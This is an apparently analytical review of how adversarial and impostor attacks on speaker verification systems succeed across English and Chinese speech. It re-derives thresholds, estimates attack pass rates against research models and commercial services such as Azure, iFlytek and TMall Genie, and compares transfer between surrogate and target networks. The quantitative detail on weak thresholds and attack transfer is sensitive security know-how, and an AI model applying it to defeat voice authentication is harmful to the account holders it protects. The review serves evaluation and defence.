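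NIST reports two costs for each speaker verifier. The actual cost uses a threshold fixed before the evaluation, while the minimum cost uses the threshold that works best on the test trials. The strict threshold in the English-to-Chinese test was also the one that worked best on the test trials, so an operator with only Chinese recordings could not have found it.

### The verifier's thresholds on Chinese speech

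The thresholds for Chinese speech come from an appendix table in Hwang and colleagues' paper. For a ResNet34 trained on CN-Celeb, the table gives 0.7349 at the equal error rate and 0.5043 at minDCF. These must be distances, because the stricter threshold is the smaller number. Subtracting each from 1 gives similarities of about 0.265 and 0.496.

The table's figures for H/ASP, the English surrogate, also confirm this reading. Its printed equal error threshold is 0.5778 and its EER is 1.18%. Its genuine trials have an average similarity of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If 0.5778 were a similarity, H/ASP would reject roughly a fifth of genuine trials. As a distance, it corresponds to a similarity of 0.42, which would reject about 1%, close to the EER.

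The listed network appears to be the one used in the cross-language test, because both are ResNet34 models trained on CN-Celeb and the paper uses the same label for them. If they were different networks, their thresholds would not be comparable and the calculations below would not hold.

| | Chinese test speech | English test speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER | 7.54% | 7.73% | 0.19 points |
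| Equal error threshold | 0.265 | 0.425 | 0.160 |
| minDCF | 0.4575 | 0.6428 | 0.185 |
| minDCF threshold | 0.496 | 0.648 | 0.153 |

The EERs are almost identical, but the equal error thresholds differ by 0.16, as they would if genuine and impostor scores both rose by about the same amount on the English recordings. The minDCF thresholds differ by nearly as much, which also suggests a general rise in scores. The rise was not perfectly uniform, however, because the minDCF itself is clearly higher on English.

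One threshold would not suit both languages, even though the EERs alone might suggest that the verifier works equally well on both. At 0.265, the equal error threshold for Chinese, the verifier would accept more than 7.73% of English-speaking impostors, and probably far more.

The difference of 0.16 doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the two test sets also differ in genre and have different speakers. Buitrago and Hernando point out that cross-language tests usually mix the effect of language with differences between speakers. The next calculation needs only the two pairs of thresholds, so it doesn't depend on what caused the difference.

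### What a verifier calibrated on Chinese would let through

The English results from Hwang and colleagues put bounds on the attack success rates at the Chinese thresholds, which they did not publish. The Chinese equal error threshold, 0.265, is lower than the English one, where 60.24% of attacks passed, so at least that share of the same recordings would pass at 0.265. The Chinese minDCF threshold, 0.496, lies between the two English thresholds, so the success rate there must be between 0.06% and 60.24%. The same reasoning puts bounds on how often the system would accept ordinary English-speaking impostors.

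The range at 0.496 is too wide to be very useful, and narrowing it requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If attack and impostor scores are each normally distributed, the two published success rates imply a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.064 for attacks. The two false acceptance rates imply a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.116 for ordinary English-speaking impostors. The table gives the limits, with estimates from these distributions in brackets.

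| Threshold | How chosen | English impostors accepted | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.265 | Equal error, Chinese speech | at least 7.73% (about half) | at least 60.24% (over 99%) |
| 0.425 | Equal error, English speech | 7.73% | 60.24% |
| 0.496 | minDCF, Chinese speech | 0.04% to 7.73% (about 2%) | 0.06% to 60.24% (about 20%) |
| 0.648 | minDCF, English speech | about 0.04% | 0.06% |

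The limits follow from the published figures, but the bracketed estimates could be far off because they assume a normal curve, which real scores rarely follow exactly, especially far from the mean. Even so, the estimates suggest that the headline figure of 0.06% could be wrong by a factor of several hundred for a bank that set its strict threshold using Chinese speech.

The estimated success rate of over 99% at the Chinese equal error threshold is less alarming than it looks, because an attacker has little need for synthetic speech if about half of all English-speaking strangers can already pass as the victim. The weakness at that threshold is the verifier's poor fit to English speakers, which better resistance to this attack alone would not fix.

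The strict Chinese threshold is a more realistic setting for a bank. The minDCF of 0.4575 on Chinese speech means that at most 0.46% of Chinese-speaking impostors pass at this threshold, compared with an estimated 2% or so of English-speaking impostors. English-speaking customers would therefore probably have weaker protection than Chinese-speaking customers, even without an adversarial attack.

All of these figures are for victims who enrolled in English. For a customer who enrolled in Chinese, both the threshold and the attack scores would change. If the scores fell by 0.16, the gap between the equal error thresholds, about 60% of attacks would pass at the Chinese equal error threshold, much as in the published test. But nobody has measured these scores, and they might fall further, so the limits in the table do not apply to the bank's typical customer.

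### Whether the attack beats an ordinary impostor

At the English minDCF threshold, the attack's 0.06% success rate is too close to the ordinary impostors' 0.04% to rule out chance. The attack probably succeeded three times in 4,708 attempts. Ordinary impostors would average about two successes in the same number of attempts, and would get three or more about 30% of the time by chance. The evidence of a difference is even weaker because the recordings come from only 40 people.

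The 0.04% figure assumes the standard cost formula with P_target = 0.01, not the misprinted version in Hwang and colleagues' appendix. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, written for a 2026 competition, uses the same weights. If Hwang and colleagues had used P_target = 0.05, as some competitions do, the FAR would have been about 0.21% and the attack would have done worse than ordinary impostors.

The attack raises scores even though it ties with ordinary impostors at the strict threshold. On the fitted curves, the average attack scores 0.44 and the average impostor 0.26, but attack scores are much less spread out. Most generated voices are moderately similar to their victims, and very few are extremely similar. Ordinary impostors are usually much less similar, but a few happen to sound very much like the victim. At a high enough threshold, only those rare coincidences pass, so the attack has no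 advantage.

In these comparisons, the impostor gets one attempt, but the attacker collects scores by submitting 50 recordings of real people from VoxCeleb's training set under the victim's name. Each recording is in effect an ordinary impostor trial, and the verifier accepts any that reach the threshold. If they passed at the average rate of 7.73%, nearly four of the 50 would pass for a typical victim. If their results were also independent, at least one would pass for 98% of victims. The voice that the attacker generates afterwards passed 60.24% of the time.

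An attacker who could see which recordings passed would therefore often have a working one before generating anything. The 98% is probably too high, because some victims' voices resemble few others and the 50 recordings may not be typical impostors. But a pass rate of only 1.8% per recording would match the attack's 60.24%, which leaves a wide margin for error.

At the English minDCF threshold, the same calculation gives about a 2% chance that at least one of the 50 recordings passes, compared with 0.06% for the generated voice. At the Chinese minDCF threshold of 0.496, the chances are roughly 65% for the 50 recordings and 20% for the generated voice. Submitting 50 strangers' voices to the Chinese-trained verifier may therefore work better than submitting the voice generated from their scores.

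The attack does much better against the English-trained systems. For Redim-S, the chance that one of the 50 recordings passes is about 54% at the equal error threshold and at most 7% at the minDCF threshold. The generated voice passed 91.65% and 59.83% of the time, respectively, so the attack clearly achieves more against these systems than repeated attempts with ordinary voices would.

Even on the Chinese-trained verifier, one generated voice is much more likely to pass at the English equal error threshold than one stranger's recording. But whether the whole attack is worthwhile depends on how many of the 50 recordings pass on their own. Hwang and colleagues collected the scores needed to determine this, but their paper reports success only for the generated voice.

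## What language does to scores when nobody is attacking

A threshold set on English speech can misstate a Chinese-trained verifier's vulnerability only if language affects the verifier's scores. The gap between Hwang and colleagues' English and Chinese thresholds may partly reflect differences in speakers and genre. Other researchers have measured the effect of language more directly, using ordinary speech and no attacks, and found that it does change scores. The most important effect for security is that two different people's voices score higher when they speak the same language.

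### Strangers who share a language

Reuter and Jessen compared only recordings of different people, so every score in their study comes from an ordinary impostor trial. Most of the speech came from GlobalPhone, in which people read sentences aloud under similar recording conditions in each language. GlobalPhone has no English, so they added English speakers from LibriSpeech, which has very similar acoustic conditions. They chose 40 speakers of each sex per language where they could, cut the recordings to five seconds, and scored every pair with a network trained on both VoxCeleb collections. These are some of the average scores for pairs of women:

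| | English | French | Russian | Mandarin | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.121 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| French | | 0.243 | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| Russian | | | 0.293 | 0.142 | 0.154 |
| Mandarin | | | | 0.392 | 0.298 |
| Korean | | | | | 0.338 |

In all 14 languages, women scored highest with others who spoke their own language, although Bulgarian women scored just as high with Russian speakers. The size of the effect varied greatly. Pairs of Mandarin speakers scored about 0.3 higher than Mandarin-English pairs, while pairs of English speakers scored only 0.03 higher.

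One threshold would therefore protect these groups very unequally. If each kind of score has a standard deviation of 0.10, a threshold of 0.354 would accept 1% of English speakers who claim to be an English-speaking customer. It would accept about 65% of Mandarin speakers who claim to be a Mandarin-speaking customer, but only 0.4% of English speakers who claim to be that customer. The 65% is rough, because Reuter and Jessen give spreads only for pairs in different languages. But the average Mandarin pair scored above the threshold, so the true figure is probably more than half.

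The effect depends on how common each language was in the network's training data. French was well represented, and French women's scores with speakers of every other language averaged between 0.06 and 0.10, whether or not the languages were related. Slavic languages were scarce, and relatedness did matter for them, with Russian women's scores averaging 0.25 with Croatian speakers but 0.08 with English speakers. Reuter and Jessen suggest that training places speakers of well-represented languages in separate regions, far from other speakers, while speakers of scarce languages end up closer together.

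For Mandarin speakers paired with speakers of other languages, the correlation between speaker score and language similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.25 with the network trained only on English. But pairs of different speakers who shared a language still scored highest on average, both on GlobalPhone and on a collection of telephone calls.

By the same logic, a network trained only on Chinese should separate Chinese speakers well and give English-speaking strangers fairly high scores. Normal curves fitted to Hwang and colleagues' results give English-speaking strangers an average score of 0.26 on the Chinese-trained verifier. This is within the 0.21 to 0.40 range that Reuter and Jessen found for strangers who shared a language that was rare in their network's training data.

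### Impostors and customers in the TidyVoice challenge

Reuter and Jessen's comparisons leave out genuine customers, who may enrol in one language and call in another. The TidyVoice 2026 challenge compared recordings from the same speaker as well as from different speakers. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (*TidyVoice*, 2026) built its dataset from Mozilla Common Voice, for which volunteers record themselves reading sentences. The training and development sets contain 4,474 people who recorded in at least two of 40 languages. The evaluation set has 2,200 speakers and adds 38 languages, and the organisers did not tell entrants the language of any recording.

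Genuine and impostor trials can each pair recordings in the same language or in different languages. Combining each kind of genuine trial with each kind of impostor trial gives four EERs. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) reports all four for the organisers' baseline system on the development set.

*Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) gives the same breakdown for an entry that adjusted the baseline's embeddings to reduce the effect of language and then normalised the scores. The last two columns show that entry's evaluation results.

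| Genuine trials | Impostor trials | Baseline, development | Entry, main evaluation list | Entry, new languages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different languages | Different languages | 1.79% | 7.08% | 8.44% |
| Different languages | Same language | 5.19% | 8.93% | 12.89% |
| Same language | Different languages | 0.88% | 6.77% | 9.23% |
| Same language | Same language | 2.97% | 8.63% | 13.33% |
| All | All | 3.07% | 8.40% | 12.15% |

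On the main evaluation list, the impostors' language affected the EER about six times as much as whether the genuine speaker switched languages. The EER rose by about 1.9 percentage points when impostors shared the victim's language, whichever genuine trials were used, and by 0.3 points when genuine speakers switched. The difference was larger at the strict thresholds used for minDCF, which rose by about 0.25 when impostors shared the victim's language and changed by less than 0.01 when genuine speakers switched.

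Reuter and Jessen's results explain why impostors who share the victim's language are harder to reject. The shared language raises their scores, bringing them closer to those of genuine speakers. When impostors speak another language, the mismatch helps the system reject them. The organisers consider this a flaw, because language should not count as evidence of identity. It also lets an impostor gain an advantage just by speaking the victim's language.

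The two effects are closer in size in the baseline's development results. Impostors who shared the victim's language added 2.1 or 3.4 points to the EER, and genuine speakers who switched languages added 0.9 or 2.2. Hosseini-Kivanani designed the adjustment to cancel the effect of switching, which may be why so little of it remained in the evaluation.

On the list with only new languages, the entry had slightly lower EERs for genuine speakers who switched languages than for those who did not. Switching is unlikely to make a person easier to recognise. The two sets of genuine trials probably contain different mixtures of speakers and languages, so small differences between rows may have other causes.

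### The official results

Hosseini-Kivanani's paper places the entry at the top of the leaderboard, but the row with the same figures is 28th of 42 in the TidyVoice Challenge's official results. The baseline had an EER of 9.06% on the main list, the median team about 5.7%, and the winner 1.39%. The breakdown by trial type therefore comes from a fairly weak system, and the best systems may depend less on language.

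*Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger entry, whose results match fourth place. It started from a network trained on 4.5 million hours of speech in 143 languages, and reached 2.46% on the main list and 4.45% on the new languages. Training the network to discard information about language lowered the development EER only from 0.95% to 0.94%.

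Forty of the 42 teams had a higher EER on the list with only new languages, but minDCF was often lower. The winner's EER rose from 1.39% to 1.95% while its minDCF fell from 0.097 to 0.058, and the baseline's figures also moved in opposite directions. Which list is harder therefore depends on the threshold, even for a single system.

EERs were far lower in development than in the evaluation. Hosseini-Kivanani's entry went from 2.18% to 8.40%, and Li, Miao and colleagues' from 0.89% to 2.46%. Tuning may explain part of the first gap, because Hosseini-Kivanani used the development recordings both to work out the language adjustment and to choose its strength. But the baseline had no such adjustment, and its EER also roughly tripled.

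The organisers' data cleaning may have made the development set too easy. Several people sometimes record under one Common Voice account, so Farhadipour and colleagues used a speaker verifier to compare each account's recordings across languages. They removed 433 of 4,907 multilingual accounts because many of their pairs scored below 0.2. Some of these accounts may have belonged to one person whose voice changed a great deal between languages. The verifier had been trained on the same two collections as the baseline, so the cleaning would tend to remove the speakers who are hardest for the baseline.

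### Genuine speakers who switch language

Researchers had seen genuine scores fall across languages before TidyVoice. The 2021 VoxCeleb challenge put extra weight on trials in different languages. Thienpondt and colleagues later analysed their third-placed entry. Before any language-specific training, their network had an EER of 2.82% on the challenge's validation trials, compared with 0.64% to 1.51% on three standard VoxCeleb tests.

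They trace the fall in genuine scores to the training data. Few speakers in VoxCeleb2 appear in more than one language, so a network can learn to treat someone's language as part of their identity. When they gave the scoring stage information about the languages in each trial, the validation EER fell from 2.11% to 1.63%, which suggests that part of the error was a correctable shift in scores.

Huh and colleagues compared three systems on the five most common languages in the same challenge, using only pairs in which both recordings were in the same language. English dominates the training data, but no system had its lowest EER on English, so more training speech in a language does not guarantee a lower EER in it. The comparison is uneven, with 282,039 English pairs and 1,066 German ones. Each language also had its own equal error threshold, so these results do not show whether scores were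 higher in one language than in another.

### What an equal error rate hides

In the TidyVoice breakdown, each of the four pairings has its own threshold, found after scoring the trials. The EERs therefore do not show the error rates each pairing would have at a single threshold fixed beforehand.

The size of the hidden shift can be estimated. If genuine and impostor scores follow normal curves with the same spread, then

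EER = Φ(−d / 2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. Take the baseline's genuine trials in one language. Against impostors who share the victim's language the EER is 2.97%, which gives d = 3.77. Against impostors in another language it is 0.88%, which gives d = 4.75. Sharing a language therefore raised the impostors' scores by about 0.98 standard deviations. The genuine trials in different languages give almost the same answer, 0.95. By the same method, switching language lowered genuine scores by about half a standard deviation.

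If an operator sets a threshold that accepts 1% of impostors who speak a different language from the customer, the shift implies that it would accept about 9% of impostors who speak the customer's language.

That estimate is unreliable at very strict thresholds. Normal curves with these averages would give the baseline a minDCF of about 0.4 over all trials, but the reported figure is 0.82, so very high impostor scores are probably much more common than the curves predict.

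*AMECxSV* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the EER can be a poor guide to performance at a fixed threshold. The paper tested one network's scores on part of the TidyVoice development set, using a standard rule that accepts a score above log 99, or about 4.6. The raw scores gave an EER of 3.60% and a normalised cost of 1.00, the same cost as rejecting everyone. The rule would reject any cosine score, since cosine scores cannot exceed 1. Rescaling the scores using trials from other speakers left the EER at 3.60% but cut the cost to 0.42. A version that also took account of whether the languages matched had a slightly better EER, 3.52%, but a worse cost, 0.55.

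Summaries of performance over all thresholds have the same weakness. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) reports one such measure, the probability that a random genuine trial outscores a random impostor trial. An older speaker verifier scored 0.975 on this measure, yet accepted only 45.3% of genuine trials at a threshold that admitted 0.1% of impostors. A newer verifier accepted 94.9% at the same false acceptance rate.

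None of the impostors in these benchmarks tries to sound like the victim, so the benchmarks cannot show how an attack's success changes with language. Language may not affect attack scores the way it affects impostor scores. If a generated voice is already close to the victim's for reasons that have little to do with language, a shared language might raise its score less than it would raise a stranger's.

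### Language or recording conditions

Speech collections in different languages usually differ in other ways too. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review, lists language, microphone, transmission channel, background noise and recording procedure as possible causes of a shift in scores.

In an early test from English to Chinese, Xia, Huang and Hansen (*Cross-Lingual Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Unsupervised Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, 2019) trained a verifier on English speech that included many telephone conversations, then tested it on 20 Mandarin speakers recorded with microphones and smartphones. The EER was 9.33%, and it fell to 7.65% after they adapted the embeddings using unlabelled Mandarin recordings. Those recordings came from the same collection as the test, so the adaptation could have corrected for the equipment and speaking style as well as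 the language. They report no result for English speech recorded in the same way, which would have helped separate these effects.

VoxCeleb and CN-Celeb raise the same problem on a larger scale. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public verifiers on 26 sets of trials. The 14 verifiers with VoxCeleb in their training data had an average EER of 2.24% on VoxCeleb and 16.09% on CN-Celeb. This gap may not come only from the change from English to Chinese. A ResNet34 trained on CN-Celeb, like the target in Hwang and colleagues' attack, had an EER of 7.47% on CN-Celeb and 8.21% on VoxCeleb. It did only slightly better in the language it was trained on, which suggests that CN-Celeb is a hard test whatever the training language.

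Genre is one reason. Shangguan and colleagues built another set of trials from CN-Celeb to test changes of genre, for example from an interview to a song. The average EER over all 18 verifiers was 27.36%, the highest of any condition in the benchmark, although all the speech was Chinese. Training data made a large difference here too. A verifier trained on about 200,000 Chinese speakers had an EER of 16.9%, while one with a related design trained on VoxCeleb had 29.6%. The first verifier's training data contained more Chinese, but probably also far more speakers and kinds of recording.

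Genre could therefore account for part of the gap between the Chinese-trained verifier's thresholds on English and Chinese speech. A person who is singing in one recording and talking in the other will tend to get a lower genuine score, which lowers the equal error threshold for CN-Celeb. The minDCF threshold is less exposed to this. For normal curves with equal spread and the usual weights, it is

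t = (g + i) / 2 + 4.6 s² / (g − i)

where g and i are the average genuine and impostor scores, s is their standard deviation, and 4.6 is log 99. At an EER of about 7.5%, g and i are about 2.9 standard deviations apart. If g then falls slightly, the first term falls and the second rises by almost the same amount, so t barely changes. If i rises by 0.01, t also rises by about 0.01.

By this calculation, the 0.15 difference between the minDCF thresholds comes mostly from higher impostor scores on English speech. Reuter and Jessen's results suggest that a network trained only on Chinese would do this. But recordings of two different people may also score higher when both are interviews, as in most of VoxCeleb, than when one person is singing and the other is acting. The formula can't separate the effects of language and genre.

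The way a test is built can introduce a confound even within one collection. In the bilingual VoxCeleb test by Nam and colleagues, only the genuine trials cross languages, so a system could answer every trial correctly by checking whether the languages match, without comparing the voices. Wei and colleagues therefore used the test only without its language labels.

Recording the same people in both languages isolates the effect of language better. Buitrago and Hernando did this with Common Voice, which uses the same recording procedure for every language. They measured how far extra training speech in one language could replace extra speech in another, on a scale where zero means the two are interchangeable. For Spanish and Portuguese, the distance from zero was 2.15 with different speakers in each language and 1.47 with the same bilingual speakers. Using bilingual speakers also reduced the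 distance by 28% for Spanish and Catalan and by 40% for Spanish and Galician, but increased it by 10% for Spanish and Basque. In three of the four pairs, roughly a third of the apparent effect of language came from comparing different people.

TidyVoice also avoids the genre problem because all its recordings are read speech, but it contains very little Mandarin. The Mozilla Data Collective, which hosts the evaluation data, appears to list only 14 Mandarin speakers and 545 of about 200,000 recordings. The TidyVoice results are good evidence that a shared language raises scores between different speakers in general, but they cannot be used to estimate the size of the shift between English and Mandarin on a Chinese-trained verifier.

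## Attack studies that changed the model or the data, with language uncontrolled

Those benchmarks included no attempts to fool the verifier. Researchers have tested for years whether adversarial recordings transfer between systems, but they usually changed the speaker network or its training data and paid little attention to language. Their results still show how much an attack can weaken when the language stays the same.

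Three of the main studies share a first author, Guangke Chen, and are easiest to tell apart by the names of their attacks. FakeBob, from *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), uses a system's scores to alter a stranger's recording until the system accepts it as the victim's. *AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured transfer among 14 speaker networks. The attack in *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which was tried on commercial products, needs no scores from the target while the attacker prepares the recordings. The dictionary attack by Marras and colleagues dates from the same period.

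These papers mostly name speech collections rather than languages, so the languages in the table come from what the collections contain. Besides VoxCeleb, the papers use LibriSpeech, Libri-Light and TIMIT, which are all English.

| Test | Surrogate's training | Target's training | Enrolment | Attack audio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeBob, research systems | Mostly English | English or mostly English | English | English | About 10% false acceptance |
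| FakeBob, TalentedSoft | No surrogate | Undisclosed | Mandarin | Mandarin | Both error rates 0.15% |
| AS2T | English or mostly English | English or mostly English | English | English | None in the published transfer results |
| QFA2SR, Azure, TalentedSoft and iFlytek | Mostly English | Undisclosed | English | English | Equal error, set by the researchers |
| QFA2SR, Jingdong | Mostly English | Undisclosed | Apparently English | Apparently English | Undisclosed |
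| QFA2SR, TMall Genie | Mostly English | Undisclosed | Chinese | Chinese | Undisclosed |
| Dictionary attack, main test | Mostly English | Same network as the surrogate | Mostly English | Mostly English | Equal error, and 1% false acceptance |

Every target whose training data are known was trained entirely or mostly on English. The language could have changed only in the tests on commercial products, whose makers do not say what speech they used for training.

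### How far transfer falls within one language

The FakeBob experiments come closest to separating the causes of a failed transfer. Chen and colleagues made attack recordings on an i-vector verifier, an older design that summarises a recording statistically, then tried them on nine other verifiers. Several of these differed from the first in a single respect.

| What differed in the target | Attacks accepted |
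|---|---|
| One setting, such as the length of the embedding | 100% |
| Several settings at once | 80% |
| Only the training collection | 67.5% |
| The design: a neural network | 38.3% |
| The design: an older statistical model | 5.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to language. The target model had the same design and settings as the surrogate but was trained on LibriSpeech instead of VoxCeleb. That change alone stopped about a third of the attacks, even though both datasets are English or mostly English. If attack success fell by a similar amount between an English and a Chinese system, the cause could therefore be the change in dataset rather than the change in language.

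These thresholds were lenient, accepting about 10% of ordinary impostors, who did nothing to their voices. The 5.0% in the last row is about half that target's rate for ordinary impostors, so the attack seems to have given no advantage. The experiments had only five victims, so small differences between rows mean little.

Later tests found even weaker transfer between systems with much in common. Chen and colleagues used nine open-source systems, all trained on VoxCeleb, and set each system's threshold at its equal error rate. Each system had to identify a speaker from ten enrolled people, choosing the best match or rejecting everyone if the best score was below the threshold. When the attacker used the best single surrogate and recordings of the victim other than the enrolled ones, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded against six of the nine targets.

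Combining several surrogates raised the success rate against every target, from 0.5% to 21.3% for one ResNet34 and from 39.8% to 60% for another network. Poor transfer was therefore partly a weakness of the earlier attacks. The English-to-Chinese test used one surrogate, and a single surrogate often fails within English too, so a low success rate in that test does not show that a change of language protects the target.

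### Why success in one direction does not predict the other

Attacks can transfer much more easily from one system to another than in the reverse direction. In the FakeBob tests, 57.9% of attacks made on the older statistical model also passed the i-vector system, but only 5.0% passed in the reverse direction. The two systems had the same training data.

AS2T found the same pattern on a larger scale. Its published transfer results come from closed-set identification, where the system always chooses one of ten enrolled speakers and has no threshold. The attacker alters an enrolled speaker's recording so that the system picks someone else. Attacks generated using a network called Xvector-C lowered the accuracy of another, ECAPA, by 42.7 percentage points, while attacks generated using ECAPA lowered Xvector-C's accuracy by only 11.4 points. Both networks were trained on VoxCeleb1, took the same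 kind of input and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, so neither language nor training data can explain the difference.

Making the system choose a particular person was harder, and the same pair still gave unequal gains, 15.5 points in one direction and 3.3 in the other. Such an attack is closer to what a bank customer would face, although a real verifier would also apply a threshold.

Part of the reason is that some networks react more strongly to small changes in a recording. Suppose an attacker makes an alteration of small, fixed size ε that raises the surrogate's score as fast as possible. The target's score then changes by roughly

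ε · |g_T| · cos θ

Here g_T is the target's gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the audio raises the target's score fastest, and how steeply the score rises. θ is the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. If the two networks swap roles, θ stays the same, but the surrogate's steepness replaces the target's. A network whose score rises less steeply is therefore harder to attack through a surrogate, even when the two gradients point in similar directions.

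Chen and colleagues gave a related explanation and measured how steeply each network responds. Of two networks trained on TIMIT, GE2E was steeper than SincNet (0.026 against 0.007). Attacks made on SincNet lowered GE2E's accuracy by 36.6 points, while attacks made on GE2E lowered SincNet's by 4.3, as the explanation predicts. But steepness only limits how far an attack can move the target. One ResNet34 was steeper than ECAPA (0.285 against 0.173), yet attacks made on Xvector-C lowered its accuracy by 7.0 points and ECAPA's by 42.7, so the angle must have differed too.

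A verifier's threshold is another source of inequality between the two language directions, because the same increase in score can lead to acceptance in one and rejection in the other. Suppose an alteration adds 0.20 to an impostor's score in both directions. With invented starting scores, an English-speaking impostor might rise from 0.25 to 0.45 on a Chinese-trained verifier, passing its threshold of 0.425. A Chinese-speaking impostor might rise from 0.10 to 0.30 on an English-trained verifier, below its threshold of 0.34.

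The attack in Hwang and colleagues' English-to-Chinese test generates a new voice instead of altering a recording, so the formula does not apply to it directly. The attack depends on how well two networks' scores agree, and that agreement is the same whichever network is the surrogate. But the voice generator is fitted only to the surrogate, and the two targets have different thresholds. The 60.24% success rate from English to Chinese is therefore weak evidence of how an attack built on Chinese speech would perform against an English-trained verifier. A tester would have to run that attack to find out whether it does better or worse.

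### Tests on Chinese commercial services

The earliest of these tests involved only one language. Chen and colleagues attacked TalentedSoft, a Chinese company's online service designed for Mandarin. They enrolled five Mandarin speakers and altered recordings of 20 others. Every attack succeeded, using an average of at most 2,500 scores returned by the service, at a threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 0.15%. Because TalentedSoft supplied the scores, the attackers needed no surrogate model. The test doesn't show whether an attack built on English would work against the service.

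The QFA2SR tests probably crossed a language boundary. All the surrogates were trained on VoxCeleb, and the targets included systems from three Chinese companies, TalentedSoft, iFlytek (speech technology) and Jingdong (online retail). Microsoft's Azure service provides a comparison. The table gives results for attackers who had recordings of the victim other than those used for enrollment. BIM, the older attack, also uses a surrogate to alter recordings.

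| Service and task | Ordinary error rate | Older attack | QFA2SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, ten enrolled people | 1.6% | 12.7% | 82.8% |
| TalentedSoft, ten enrolled people | 5.1% | 6.5% | 27.4% |
| iFlytek, ten enrolled people | 14% | 15.5% | 39.5% |
| Azure, one person and a fixed phrase | 0.72% | 13.0% | 61.9% |
| Jingdong, one person and a fixed phrase | at most 0.5% | 12% | 66% |

In the first three rows, the attack worked much less well on the two Chinese services than on Azure. Stricter thresholds cannot explain the difference. At the equal error threshold, iFlytek accepted 14% of recordings from people who had not enrolled, nearly nine times Azure's rate, but it accepted fewer than half as many attacks as Azure did. A threshold strict enough to bring iFlytek's false acceptance rate down to Azure's would have stopped even more attacks.

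But the attack did more than exploit those lenient thresholds. The 14% is how often iFlytek accepts a stranger as any of the ten enrolled people, whereas the attacker had to pass as one chosen victim. If false acceptances were spread evenly, a stranger would pass as that victim about 1.4% of the time. The attack succeeded 39.5% of the time.

The change of language might explain why attacks transferred less well to TalentedSoft and iFlytek. But Jingdong is also a Chinese service, and it accepted slightly more attacks than Azure, even though its ordinary error rates were as low. Cloned voices passed 40% of the time on Jingdong and 10% on Azure. Cloning needs no surrogate, so the services evidently differ in ways unrelated to the mismatch between an English surrogate and a Chinese target. The companies don't disclose their network designs or training speech, and a Chinese company may well train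 on English too.

TalentedSoft's own error rates were 0.15% in the Mandarin test and 5.1% in the English one, which suggests that it handles Mandarin better. The tests were several years apart, and the second involved ten enrolled people instead of one, so language may account for only part of the difference.

The thresholds raise the same problem as in the English-to-Chinese experiment. Azure, TalentedSoft and iFlytek returned scores and left customers to choose a threshold, so Chen and colleagues chose one themselves, apparently using English speech from LibriSpeech. A Chinese bank that calibrated on its own customers' speech might set a lower threshold, and the same attack recordings would then pass at least as often as in the table. Nobody has published the scores needed to check this.

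### A Chinese voice assistant

The QFA2SR test closest to an attack on an ordinary Chinese customer involved TMall Genie, Alibaba's smart speaker. Volunteers enrolled with its Chinese phrase, and the attackers enrolled the same volunteers on their surrogate models using other Chinese sentences. They then played Chinese attack audio through a loudspeaker 1.5 metres from the device. The attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 60% on Google Assistant and 46% on Apple's Siri, both tested in English.

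If TMall Genie's verifier was trained mainly on Chinese speech, this is good evidence that an attacker with English-trained surrogates can threaten Chinese-speaking users. Unlike Hwang and colleagues' test, this test used Chinese enrolments and the threshold that the maker had set for its product. That threshold was not unusually lenient, since the researchers found ordinary error rates of at most 0.4% when they checked.

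This study does not measure the effect of language, because the three assistants differ in many other ways and only six people took part. The attackers also had recordings of each victim, which the 50-score attack does not need. Because they had recordings in Chinese, they did not have to rely entirely on English speech.

Attacks also improved between 2019 and 2023, so old failures are a poor guide to present risk. FakeBob's reported success rate against Azure's fixed-phrase verifier was 10%, but Azure processed only ten of the 200 recordings and rejected the rest as too noisy. One recording succeeded, so the rate over all 200 was 0.5%. Four years later, QFA2SR reached 61.9% on the same kind of task. When the attacker could choose the most promising recordings and try up to four, QFA2SR succeeded against every Azure target and 96% of Jingdong targets.

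iFlytek rated the vulnerability a moderate risk and paid a 1,000 yuan reward, and TalentedSoft said it would plan a fix. The companies may have changed their products since.

### One attack, several apparent strengths

The dictionary attack's success depended heavily on the threshold, even without any change of language. When the threshold was moved from the equal error point to one that accepts 1% of ordinary impostors, the average share of enrolled people the attack matched fell from about 97% to 69.5% for women and 38.0% for men.

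Marras and colleagues also tried a second threshold with a nominal false acceptance rate of 1%. The system stored the average of ten recordings per person, but this threshold apparently came from comparisons between single recordings. At this threshold, the same attack recordings matched 84.7% of women and 63.3% of men. It was too lenient for this system, and even unaltered recordings matched 6.9% of women, compared with 2.4% at the properly calibrated threshold. A tester could have reported either set of attack results under the same label, "1% false acceptance".

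Language might affect this kind of attack in the same way as the speaker's sex. Women's unaltered recordings tended to score higher against one another than men's did, so one voice could match more of them. Reuter and Jessen found that Mandarin-speaking strangers also score unusually high against one another on a VoxCeleb-trained verifier. A dictionary attack might therefore match more Mandarin speakers than English speakers on such a system. Marras and colleagues divided their results by sex but not by language, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

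Tests of voice anonymisation can run into a similar problem. Anonymisation software alters a recording to hide who is speaking, and the evaluator plays the attacker by using a speaker verifier to link altered recordings to their speakers. Here a high EER means good privacy, and 50% means the attacker is only guessing. In an invented example, an evaluator retrains the attack model on a different speech collection, and the EER falls from 40% to 25% on one test set but rises from 20% to 30% on another.

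Neither training collection would then give the stronger attacker on both test sets, so an evaluator who tried only one collection would overestimate privacy on one of the sets. Similarly, if an English-trained surrogate fails against a Chinese bank in a cross-language test, an attacker with different training data may still succeed.

### Enrolment in one language, attack in another

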